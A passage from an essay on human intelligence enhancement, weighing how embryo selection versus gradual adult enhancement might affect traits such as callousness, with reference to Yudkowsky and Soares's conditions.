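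Whether enhanced people could be trusted may depend on how they were enhanced, as well as by how much. Repeated selection might have to raise a polygenic score by about 10 SD to add 3.3 SD of intelligence. The child could have an IQ that many people already have, but a combination of genetic variants that nobody has ever had. Suppose the score has a correlation of just 0.03 with callousness, which is too weak to matter in ordinary life. Raising the score by 10 SD would then raise average callousness by 0.3 SD and roughly double the share of people more than 2 SD above the mean for it. The correlation could equally be negative, which would make the children kinder on average. Geneticists could also try to select against callousness if they had a reliable score for it.

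Choosing the best of ten ordinary embryos shifts the score by only about 1.1 SD, so the same correlation would have almost no effect. The claim that enhanced people would be like everyone else is therefore most reliable for the methods that enhance them least.

Treating adults would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions best. The organisers could choose people with a long record of altruism, raise their intelligence in small steps, and stop if their behaviour changed. Methods that act before birth would give a child the whole gain at once, before anyone could judge the child's character.
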